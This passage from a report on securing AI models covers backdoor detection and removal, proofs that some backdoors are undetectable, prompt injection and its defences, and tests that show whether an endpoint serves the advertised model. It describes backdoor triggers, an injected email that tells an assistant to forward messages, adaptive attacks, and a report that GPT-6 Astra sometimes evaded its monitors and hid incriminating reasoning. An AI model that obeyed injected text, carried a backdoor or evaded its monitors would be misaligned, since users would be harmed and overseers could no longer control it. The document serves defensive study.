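The study does not report what share of the poison the screening caught. Judging by the expected numbers, it was between a third and a half. Screening therefore did better than questioning the finished model, which revealed nothing to auditors who did not know which politician was involved.

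The researchers write that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. However, two clean conversations also got the top rating in each sample, so a clean dataset would probably produce flags too. At these rates, screening a million conversations, 250 of them poisoned, would find about 100 of the poisoned ones and wrongly flag about 20,000 clean ones. The poisoned conversations were also conspicuous, since they showed an assistant encouraging extremists. Screening does much worse against poison with no visible sign of its purpose, as in Phantom Transfer.

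### Signals inside a running model

A probe is a simple classifier that an inspector trains on a model's internal activity. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and others in which probes accurately separated normal from backdoored behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used a related tool, the sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity down into separate features. It studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters whose triggers made them continue English text in French or German. Certain features almost perfectly separated prompts containing a trigger from those without one. Some of these features did not control the language switch, but suppressing certain other features prevented it.

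The researchers in *LLM Forensics* already knew the triggers. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to compare with normal ones. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to infer the trigger from the model's internal activity without such prompts. The attempt succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Probes may be more useful for monitoring a live system, where the attacker eventually has to send the trigger. An attacker can prepare for this monitoring too. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to keep their internal activity on ordinary prompts close to the original model's, so that there would be less change to detect. Excluding the largest models, which the training had ruined, backdoors that produced negative answers still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts. Backdoors that switched off refusals mostly failed,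 working on about 9% of prompts compared with 39% after ordinary training.

### Removing a backdoor

Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor without harming the rest of the model is an unsolved scientific problem. Fine-tuning on clean data failed to remove backdoors in Khilar's experiments, as it had in Hu and colleagues'. After one more pass through clean data, the backdoors still worked 99% of the time.

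Pruning, which deletes part of the network, gives mixed results. Hughes and colleagues deleted half of the models' attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another. This reduced the share of prompts on which backdoors switched off refusals from 21% to about 10%, and the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that produced negative answers were harder to remove. They worked more often after the researchers deleted 90% of the network, even though the models' knowledge scores had fallen to the level of guessing.

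In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues propose planting extra backdoors with known triggers. They found that these cluster with the unknown backdoors in the model's internal activity, so further training to restore normal answers can remove both.

Once an inspector has found a trigger, filtering it out of prompts is much simpler than editing the model's weights. Khilar deleted the recovered token from every prompt before it reached the model. The average success rate of six backdoors fell from 100% to 5%, compared with 10% after an edit to the weights. Such a filter protects only the systems that use it and does not block other triggers. A company that still has an approved version from before the backdoor would be safer going back to it.

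### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better tools will not find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an attacker can build backdoors that no efficient test will detect.

A proof that black-box inspection can fail to find hidden behaviour uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a component to the model that checks whether an input contains a valid signature and, if so, changes the output. Only someone with the secret key can produce such an input. An inspector who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to see any difference, so the proof holds as long as secure signatures exist. Model signing relies on the same assumption. An inspector with access to the weights might notice the extra component.

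Their white-box result is stronger but applies to fewer models. An inspector who can see the architecture, weights and training data still cannot detect the backdoor. The proof covers certain simple networks that use randomly chosen numbers to transform their inputs before learning from them. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training method but chooses numbers that contain a hidden pattern.

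Finding the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that experts believe no efficient program can solve. According to Khilar's summary, the proof for one type of network assumes that it is hard to find a hidden periodic pattern in noisy data, a problem called continuous learning with errors. For the other type, it assumes that it is hard to find a hidden direction that involves only a few of many variables, a problem called sparse principal component analysis.

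Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that some backdoors in classifiers are impossible to detect under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their white-box proof does not cover large language models trained in the usual way. Later work has extended the theory, and Khilar cites a 2026 result by Bogdanov and others that, for a class of deep networks, even unlimited computing power would not help an inspector find a backdoor.

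These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights or controls the random numbers behind them. An attacker who can only poison the data has to rely on training to install the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues, in Khilar's summary, that poisoned data cannot teach a model to check for a trigger if the check is too hard to learn, and that an inspector with the weights can reconstruct any check the model can learn. Existing tools are far from doing this reliably, but if the argument holds, undetectable backdoors would mainly be a danger from dishonest developers and insiders.

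It may still be possible to prevent hidden behaviour that cannot be detected. In the white-box proof, the attacker needs control of the random numbers. A customer could insist that an independent party supply them and check that the developer used them, although this check would be difficult for a large model.

### Should inspectors see the weights?

Casper and others argued in a 2024 paper that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. With access to the weights, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, examine internal activity and fine-tune the model to expose hidden abilities. They can also learn a lot from the training data and the developer's records of how it built the model.

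The secret-loyalty study is evidence that black-box methods can fail badly. Lamerton and Roger did not try any white-box methods on their models, so the study does not show whether those would have succeeded. They cite an earlier exercise by Marks and others in which auditors using sparse autoencoders found a hidden objective, while direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions.

Developers have good reasons to withhold weights. Each extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal the weights, and a developer cannot recall them once they are stolen. A thief could also use further training to remove the model's safeguards, or sell the model to a competitor.

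Auditors may not need their own copy of the model. Microsoft's scanner only has to run the model and record its outputs and attention. A developer could therefore run the scanner on its own computers while the auditor watches, and hand over only the top candidates and their scores. The auditor would need to check that the scanned file has the same hash as the approved one. Khilar's method would be harder to arrange, because the developer would also have to provide the base model and several clean fine-tuned versions.

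The white-box experiments described here used models whose weights the researchers could download or had trained themselves. Having the developer test a closed commercial model is enough if the suspect is an outside data supplier, but not if the suspect is the developer or one of its senior staff.

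## Defending deployed models against adversarial inputs

An attacker who cannot alter a model may still be able to choose its inputs. Tiny changes to a photograph can make an image classifier give the wrong label, and prompt injection can make a language model follow the attacker's instructions. Checking hashes and signatures does not help against these adversarial inputs, because the model itself is unchanged. The attacker also does not need to poison the training data, because these attacks exploit what the model learned from clean data.

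### Why the attacks work on an unaltered model

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers make a classifier err by adding perturbations (changes too small for people to notice) to its inputs. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the most damaging change to each pixel, while one with only black-box access has to work from the model's answers.

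A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An attacker changes every value by 1/255, a single step of brightness, in whichever direction raises the total. The total rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.015. A classifier can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes. Real networks are more complicated, but they behave much like this sum when the input changes very little.

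Prompt injection exploits a language model's training to follow instructions. The model receives the system prompt, the user's request and any web page it looks up as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but training only makes the model tend to respect them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes direct attacks, in which users try to override the operator's instructions, from indirect attacks, in which third-party material redirects an agent beyond what its user asked. The user is usually the victim of an indirect attack. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a supplier's email that contains invisible instructions to forward other messages.

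### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for perturbations by showing it the most damaging ones during training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) is the standard reference for the method, which solves this problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ is the classifier's weights, x is an image and y is its correct label. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and E is the average over the training data. The inner part of the formula finds the change δ to the image that raises the loss most within a size limit ε. The outer part finds the weights that minimise the average of that worst loss.

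Finding the exact worst change to an input is impractical for a large network, so the training program approximates it with several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If it takes ten steps, each update of the weights needs about 11 times the usual computation. An attacker with a better search may still find a damaging change that training missed, and can also use changes outside the limit set in training, such as rotating the image.

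Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose a classifier could identify animals from the fine texture of their fur, which is right 95% of the time, or from their shape, which is right 85% of the time. Ordinary training would favour texture. But if an attacker can change the texture completely within the limit ε, adversarial training will favour shape. The classifier then resists the attack but makes three times as many mistakes on ordinary images.

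### A guarantee for small changes

Randomised smoothing provides a mathematical guarantee instead of relying on a search for attacks. The program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and runs the classifier on all of them. The most common label becomes the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee for this method with Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve. The answer cannot change as long as the perturbation is smaller than

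R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01,

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, so the guarantee does not cover even this change. If the attacker spread the change evenly over all 150,528 values, the guarantee would cover only changes of less than one brightness step per value.

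The program has to estimate p_A by sampling. To be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.99 for a single input, it would have to run the classifier on about 690 noisy copies and get the same label every time. More noise can extend the radius, but it also hides details the classifier needs. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was correct and provably stable within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images.

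A stable answer may still be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack by certifying how large a region around the manipulated image keeps the wrong label. The shape of the region matters too. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), ordinary Gaussian smoothing covers only a sphere around the input, so researchers have developed other kinds of noise for other shapes.

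These methods do not give a comparable guarantee against hidden instructions. The proof relies on a distance within which the correct answer stays the same, but in text, adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning. The attacker also has no reason to keep the change small. Someone who owns a web page can write all of it, and a useful assistant has to respond to what pages contain. A guarantee covering every change of up to five words would not cover an added paragraph.

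Language models that accept images are exposed to both kinds of attack. Li and colleagues cite studies in which slightly altered images got past safety filters or made agents leak conversations. Smoothing the part of the model that processes images might make some of these attacks harder, but it would not stop an attacker from writing instructions in the picture.

### Filtering inputs and outputs

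Operators of language models can add a filter, which is a separate classifier that checks text before the model reads it or checks the model's answers and actions before they take effect. Filters leave the main model unchanged, so operators can update a filter without retraining the model.

The safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 include filters for harmful requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. After a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on the model, Anthropic added a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers one known technique, so it does not predict how well the classifier will block new ones.

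The successors Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also share their weights, which makes it possible to measure how much the safeguards reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a footnote in Anthropic's own results showing that the cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points through losses on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

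False alarms are a particular problem for agents, because an agent may read many documents in one task. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of clean documents and a task requires 50 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. An operator can remove just the suspicious passage and let the agent continue, but sometimes the task depends on that passage.

### Training models to prefer trusted instructions

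Developers also train language models to follow the operator and the user when other text conflicts with them. OpenAI does this using GPT-Red, an automated attacker that learns to find weaknesses through self-play (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI trains its models to resist the attacks while still completing legitimate tasks. This resembles adversarial training of classifiers, with GPT-Red searching for the worst case. But the attacks have no size limit ε, so the developer cannot say which attacks the search has covered.

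In OpenAI's internal tests, resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. GPT-Red was used in both the training and the tests, which may have inflated the result. In a test with the security company Gray Swan, using 1,810 of the company's attacks, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. According to The Decoder, the figure in Gray Swan's test for Anthropic's Opus 5 was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

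The models that most people use may be less resistant. In October 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's free users GPT-6 Luna and most paying users GPT-6 Sol. A Chinese news report on the models' system card (鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*) puts resistance to indirect injection at 95.80% for Luna and 97.13% for Sol. If the test was the same as Astra's, attacks on Luna succeeded about 20 times as often as attacks on Astra.

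An agent's resistance to adversarial inputs also depends on what it is doing. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company should therefore look for test results from the kind of work it plans to give the agent.

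Training on more attack examples does not necessarily make a model harder to hijack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain one attack repeated many times.

### Denying authority to untrusted text

An operator can also assume that some injections will succeed and restrict what the agent is able to do. An assistant that only has to summarise emails does not need permission to send them. If it lacks that permission, hidden text in an email could still distort its summary but could not make it forward the inbox.

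Progent enforces rules about which tools an agent may use and how, checking each action against them. CaMeL separates planning from reading untrusted documents by using two language models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other, which cannot use any tools, reads the documents and extracts the information the program needs, so a web page can supply a price or a date but cannot add a step to the plan. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks actions that break the operator's rules.

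Attackers can still exploit the actions an agent is permitted to take. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in an email. The agent needs permission to make payments, and an attacker who controls the email can try to change the account number. *MetaPI* (2026), which builds injection tests from existing tests of agents, found that attacks that divert an action succeeded more often than attacks that add a new one. Rules about the recipient would help, such as allowing payments only to accounts the company has already approved.

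Injection attacks succeed more often when the user's request is vague. In banking tasks from *AutoDojo* (2026), another set of injection tests, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash agent succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9% of the time when the request specified everything.

Asking the user to approve important actions gives some protection. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. A policy on when to ask for approval reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. However, the models could fail to follow the policy, because it was only an instruction. Payment software that blocks transactions until the user approves them sets a firmer limit, provided the user reads each request before approving it.

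### What the defences cost

Four works from 2026 measured both attack success and the share of tasks agents completed: *AutoDojo*, *The Devil is in the Context*, *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Arrows in the table point from the undefended agent's result to the defended agent's.

| Defence | Test | Attack success | Tasks completed |
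|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filter) | *AutoDojo*, DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Under 10% → 0.0% | 89.5% → 54.4% |
| PromptArmor (filter) | *The Devil is in the Context*, GPT-4o mini | 45% → 12.5% | 70% → 75% |
| Meta-SecAlign (training) | *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Llama 3.1 8B on messaging tasks | 23.8% → 2.9% | 52.4% → 28.6% |
| CaMeL (limited authority) | *The Devil is in the Context*, GPT-4o mini | 45% → 5% | 70% → 32.5% |
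| Progent (limited authority) | *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, messaging tasks | 58% → 10.8% | 47.5% → 20.8% |

The PIGuard and Meta-SecAlign rows show tasks completed without an attack, while the others show tasks completed under attack, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The samples were also small. Five of 40 attacks succeeded against PromptArmor (12.5%) and two of 40 against CaMeL (5%), too few to show that CaMeL is safer. With Meta-SecAlign, the number of completed tasks fell from 11 to 6 out of 21.

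Still, four of the five defences made the agent much less useful. PIGuard's result is the most striking, because DeepSeek-v4-Pro already resisted more than 90% of these attacks unaided. The filter stopped the rest, but it also prevented the agent from finishing about two in five of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The other named models in the table are old or small, and a stronger model might work better under CaMeL's restrictions. Progent also required about 15 times as many calls to the language model, which would raise the operator's costs and make users wait longer.

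Training can sometimes reduce successful attacks while also helping a model complete more tasks. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* proposes a method that reduced the attack success rate on banking tasks from 27.1% to 5.6%, while completed tasks rose from 4 to 7 out of 16. On messaging tasks, the method stopped every attack, but completed tasks fell from 11 to 7 out of 21.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these figures come from fixed collections of attacks that were not written for the specific defence being tested. A real attacker can study the defence, try an attack and revise it based on the result. Many published defences have failed when researchers attacked them this way. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites one study in which such attacks got past eight defences more than half the time, and another in which they got past twelve more than 90% of the time.

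A proper test gives the attacker a description of the defence and a set number of attempts, and counts the defence as failing a scenario if any attempt succeeds. *AutoDojo* does something similar by generating new attacks against each defended agent. With the PIGuard filter in place, fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro never succeeded, but adapted ones succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% of the time on banking tasks. Both rates were higher than the fixed attacks achieved with no filter.

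An adaptive test can still be too weak. Progent allowed 4.2% of standard attacks on average and only 2.6% of adaptive ones. A properly adapted attacker should have done at least as well with the adaptive attacks, since the standard ones were still available. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* acknowledges that its single handmade attack on one weak model may explain the low figure. In *MetaPI*'s tests, a GPT model used to write attacks succeeded only 29% of the time, because it often refused to write them. A company testing its defences with this model could easily have mistaken those refusals for a strong defence.

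*MetaPI* concludes that no existing defence combines strong security with strong usefulness under realistic adaptive testing. Anthropic's result for browser agents looks better. The Decoder reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, though even if those scenarios are representative, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%. *FrontierBreach*, a test by the security company PromptArmor (not the filter of the same name), reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider in long office tasks. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses. Its result does not contradict Anthropic's, because the tasks were different.

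### Monitoring and limiting damage

Scheduled tests and rollbacks, which help with a bad update, are less useful against adversarial inputs because the model has not changed and there may be no better version to restore. Monitoring can still help by limiting how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose attempts are independent and each has a 0.21% chance of success, the failure rate in OpenAI's internal test of Astra. An attacker who gets 1,000 tries has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If the operator notices the probing and closes the account after 20 tries, the chance falls to about 4%.

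Repeated probing is easiest to spot when it comes from one account. Attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts, so the operator should also look for similar text arriving from different users or web pages. If the model is downloadable, an attacker can practise on a private copy that the operator can't monitor, and send only the version that works.

Logs need to include the documents an agent read as well as the user's request, since the owner of a malicious page can change it back after the attack. With an exact copy, investigators can find which other agents read the same text and add the attack to future tests. These logs will often contain private messages, so the operator has to restrict access to them and decide how long to keep them.

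OpenAI monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever it uses tools. But the company found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to, and was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. An injected instruction could tell the agent to hide what it is doing, so a monitor should check the agent's actions, such as the files it opened and the addresses it contacted, as well as its reasoning.

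The operator can also limit in advance the damage one successful attack can do. An agent with a spending limit of $200 a day can lose at most $200 before the next day's review. Giving it access to only one customer's records at a time prevents a single malicious email from exposing the whole database. A short delay before it deletes files or sends payments gives someone time to cancel.

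## Checking a served model from outside

A provider could quantise the model behind an endpoint, retrain it or swap it for a cheaper one without telling its customers. Customers don't have the model file, so they can't compare its hash and can only look for changes in the model's answers.

Customers can check a served model by comparing its answers with reference answers, and the problems they can detect depend on the reference. Answers saved from an endpoint last month can help show whether it has changed since, but not whether it was already running the wrong model. To test whether an endpoint runs the advertised model, a customer needs answers from a trusted copy. If the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. For a closed model such as GPT-5, the only reference is the developer's own endpoint. Outsiders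 can use it to check a reseller, but they have only the developer's past answers to check the developer's endpoint itself.

### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model calculates a score z for every possible next token. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities and then picks a token at random:

P(i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the software takes the token with the highest score.

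Answers can vary even at T = 0. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the arithmetic. Researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), identify this as the main cause, because batch size varies with the load on the servers. Successive requests may also go to different chips. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly over two weeks, and the probabilities of the next token kept fluctuating around their averages. One changed answer therefore doesn't show that the model has changed, so a tester has to look for a change in the pattern across many answers.

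### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a standard statistical problem: could one distribution of answers have produced both sets? In their main version, the tester collects an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the endpoint, and the same number from a reference copy. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The test then calculates

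D = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the endpoint's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

If both sets come from the same model, the endpoint's answers should resemble the reference answers as closely as the reference answers resemble one another, and D should be near zero. Suppose answers agree at 12 positions on average within each set but at only 9 between the sets. Then D = 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To find out whether 6 is unusually large, the tester compares the reference model with itself many times and counts how often D is at least 6 by chance.

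In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models whose text carried a hidden statistical watermark. It nearly always detected a completely different model, although its power fell to about 75% for some pairs within Meta's Llama family. It was weak at distinguishing full numerical precision from half precision, which many providers use.

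The researchers then tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. They set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so chance would explain about 0.3 failures. Perplexity's endpoints failed with every set of prompts. On one set, its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

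### Tracking log probabilities

Each of Gao and colleagues' tests cost less than $1, but a customer who wants to know when an endpoint changes has to keep testing. Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper signal. Some endpoints return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens along with the token they chose. These are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token, and they contain far more information than the token alone. The test has four steps:

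1. Send the prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities. Collect ten replies now and ten later.
2. Average each token's log probability within each set. If a reply leaves out a token that appears in others, use the lowest value in that reply.
3. Take the average distance between the two sets of averages, S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|, where n is the number of tokens.
4. Shuffle the 20 replies into two random groups of ten, recalculate S, and repeat many times. The share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

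For example, three tokens might have average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.6 and −2.9 at first and −0.7, −1.5 and −2.6 later. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, so S = 0.2. If only 1% of the shuffles reach 0.2, ordinary fluctuation is unlikely to explain the change.

To measure how well this works, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting some weights or adding noise. They scored each method by its AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

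| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges of the top two scores overlap, so the method's main advantage over the algebra questions is its lower price. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one request per prompt each hour, so a monitor needs several hours to collect each set of replies. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

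Frequent testing can produce many false alarms. An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so raising an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5% would produce about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, during which this rule would have produced almost 19,000 false alarms. Instead, they compared the latest 24 replies with the previous 24 every hour and recorded a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0.

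That left 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. No provider confirmed any. The researchers had asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Two of the 37 are probably the same change, seen on both the free and the paid version of a model. Another was probably superficial, because the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

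The higher threshold also made the monitor less sensitive. An S of 1.0 means a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the monitor would have missed many of the small alterations that the method detected in the laboratory.

Of the 710 endpoints that researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without them. It searches for prompts after which the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, such a prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the same token appears every time.

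The monitor sends five of these prompts three times each. If nothing has changed and each prompt's two tied tokens are equally likely, a given prompt will still return the same token all three times 25% of the time, but all five will do so only about once in 1,000 checks. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog independently confirmed one of these, recording that on 29 January the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

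### When a provider swaps only some answers

A dishonest provider could save money by sending one request in ten to a cheaper model, and the average test result would barely change. Honest providers also differ from one another, because they choose their own temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts. A test strict enough to detect the swap may therefore flag honest providers too.

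Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, separate the two by noting that a provider's settings usually shift all its answers together, while a substitute model adds individual answers that look odd. Their test needs the weights of the claimed model. The tester runs that model over each response and adds up the surprise of its tokens, which is the negative of their log probabilities. The response's score is

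z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

where the expected surprise and the standard deviation come from the model's own probabilities. If a response has a surprise of 245, and the model's probabilities imply 200 with a standard deviation of 12, then z = 3.75.

Suppose a customer collects 200 responses from an endpoint advertised as serving Qwen3.8-27B, but the provider has sent about 20 of the requests to an older model. The provider also uses a higher temperature than the customer assumed, so the scores average 0.8 instead of zero. The customer tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the total of the scores closest to zero. This removes the batch-wide shift, but nine responses still score above 3.

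The tester compares the count of nine with a threshold set beforehand by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, the tester finds the count that 95% of honest batches do not exceed, and uses the highest as the threshold. For long responses from this model, the threshold was 5, so the endpoint fails. If honest scores followed a perfect bell curve, an average of only 0.27 in 200 responses would score above 3, but penalties and system prompts produce extra outliers that fitting the temperature cannot remove.

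Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on any of them. They relied on the providers' documentation and a short check of the temperature setting to decide which endpoints were honest, so an undisclosed substitute could have been among them. They then mixed real responses from substitute models into genuine ones. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the test had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. The results for Qwen3.8-27B include all three of the others:

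| Substitute | Power, short responses | Power, long responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, served by another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, served by its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The test entirely failed to detect the previous release of the same model when the developer's own platform served it with default settings and long responses. Doubling the number of requests did not help, and even at 25% substitution the power was only 7%. The test did much better when another provider served the same release, so its success depends on both the substitute model and how the provider runs it.

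Older tests performed worse. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gets one answer per prompt from the endpoint and many from a local copy of the model, then ranks the endpoint's answer among the others by how predictable its words are. If the endpoint is serving the right model, the ranks should spread evenly. When Mei and colleagues recalibrated this test and one by Gao and colleagues to accept the same range of legitimate settings, neither detected 10% substitution in the main experiments with short responses. Accepting more settings had raised the detection thresholds so much that a partial substitution could fall below them.

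### Fingerprints from repeated mistakes

API-TAIL cannot check a reseller of Claude or GPT models, because those models' weights are secret. A fingerprint, a set of answers that one model gives and others do not, needs only the developer's official endpoint as a reference. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds its fingerprints from obscure numerical facts. Most models agree on well-known facts, and a model's answers about extremely obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. On some questions in between, a model gives the same answer every time, often a wrong one. For example, a mountain's height would make a good test question if one model always got it wrong by the same 113 metres.

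The tester keeps the questions that the official endpoint answers consistently, then asks them again to measure how often its answers change. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers changed on 1.3% of 224 questions, or about three. Because three is too few to estimate the rate precisely, the test allows for a true rate of up to about 4.4%, or ten questions. One reseller's version differed from the official answers on 13.4%, or about 30 questions if it answered them all. Chance would almost never produce that many.

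The researchers tried every pairing of 16 commercial models in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price class, and the test detected all 155 substitutions. It raised no false alarms when they retested the 16 genuine models, or in 28 later retests with a larger group. No false alarms in 44 retests is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. The test is less sensitive to partial substitution. In simulations, reaching 95% power took two rounds of questions and a substitution rate of 15% to 34% for budget models, or 22% to 55% for models of similar quality.

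Fang and colleagues also ran genuine models with various system prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents. Their test flagged none of these 30 cases, and Gao and colleagues' test flagged 29. Fang and colleagues count the 29 as false alarms, but Gao and colleagues designed their test to detect any difference in the answers, and a new system prompt changes the answers. API-TAIL likewise flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% of those with long ones. A customer who only wants to know whether the weights are right should choose a test that ignores such additions. A customer who approved the model with a particular system prompt, or with none, would want to be alerted to them.

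### Resellers that misstate their model

OpenAI does not offer direct access to its models in China, Russia or Iran, so resellers sell access there. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 resellers whose addresses appear in the code of 187 research papers. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of those papers. If a reseller substitutes another model, the published results describe a model the researchers did not intend to study.

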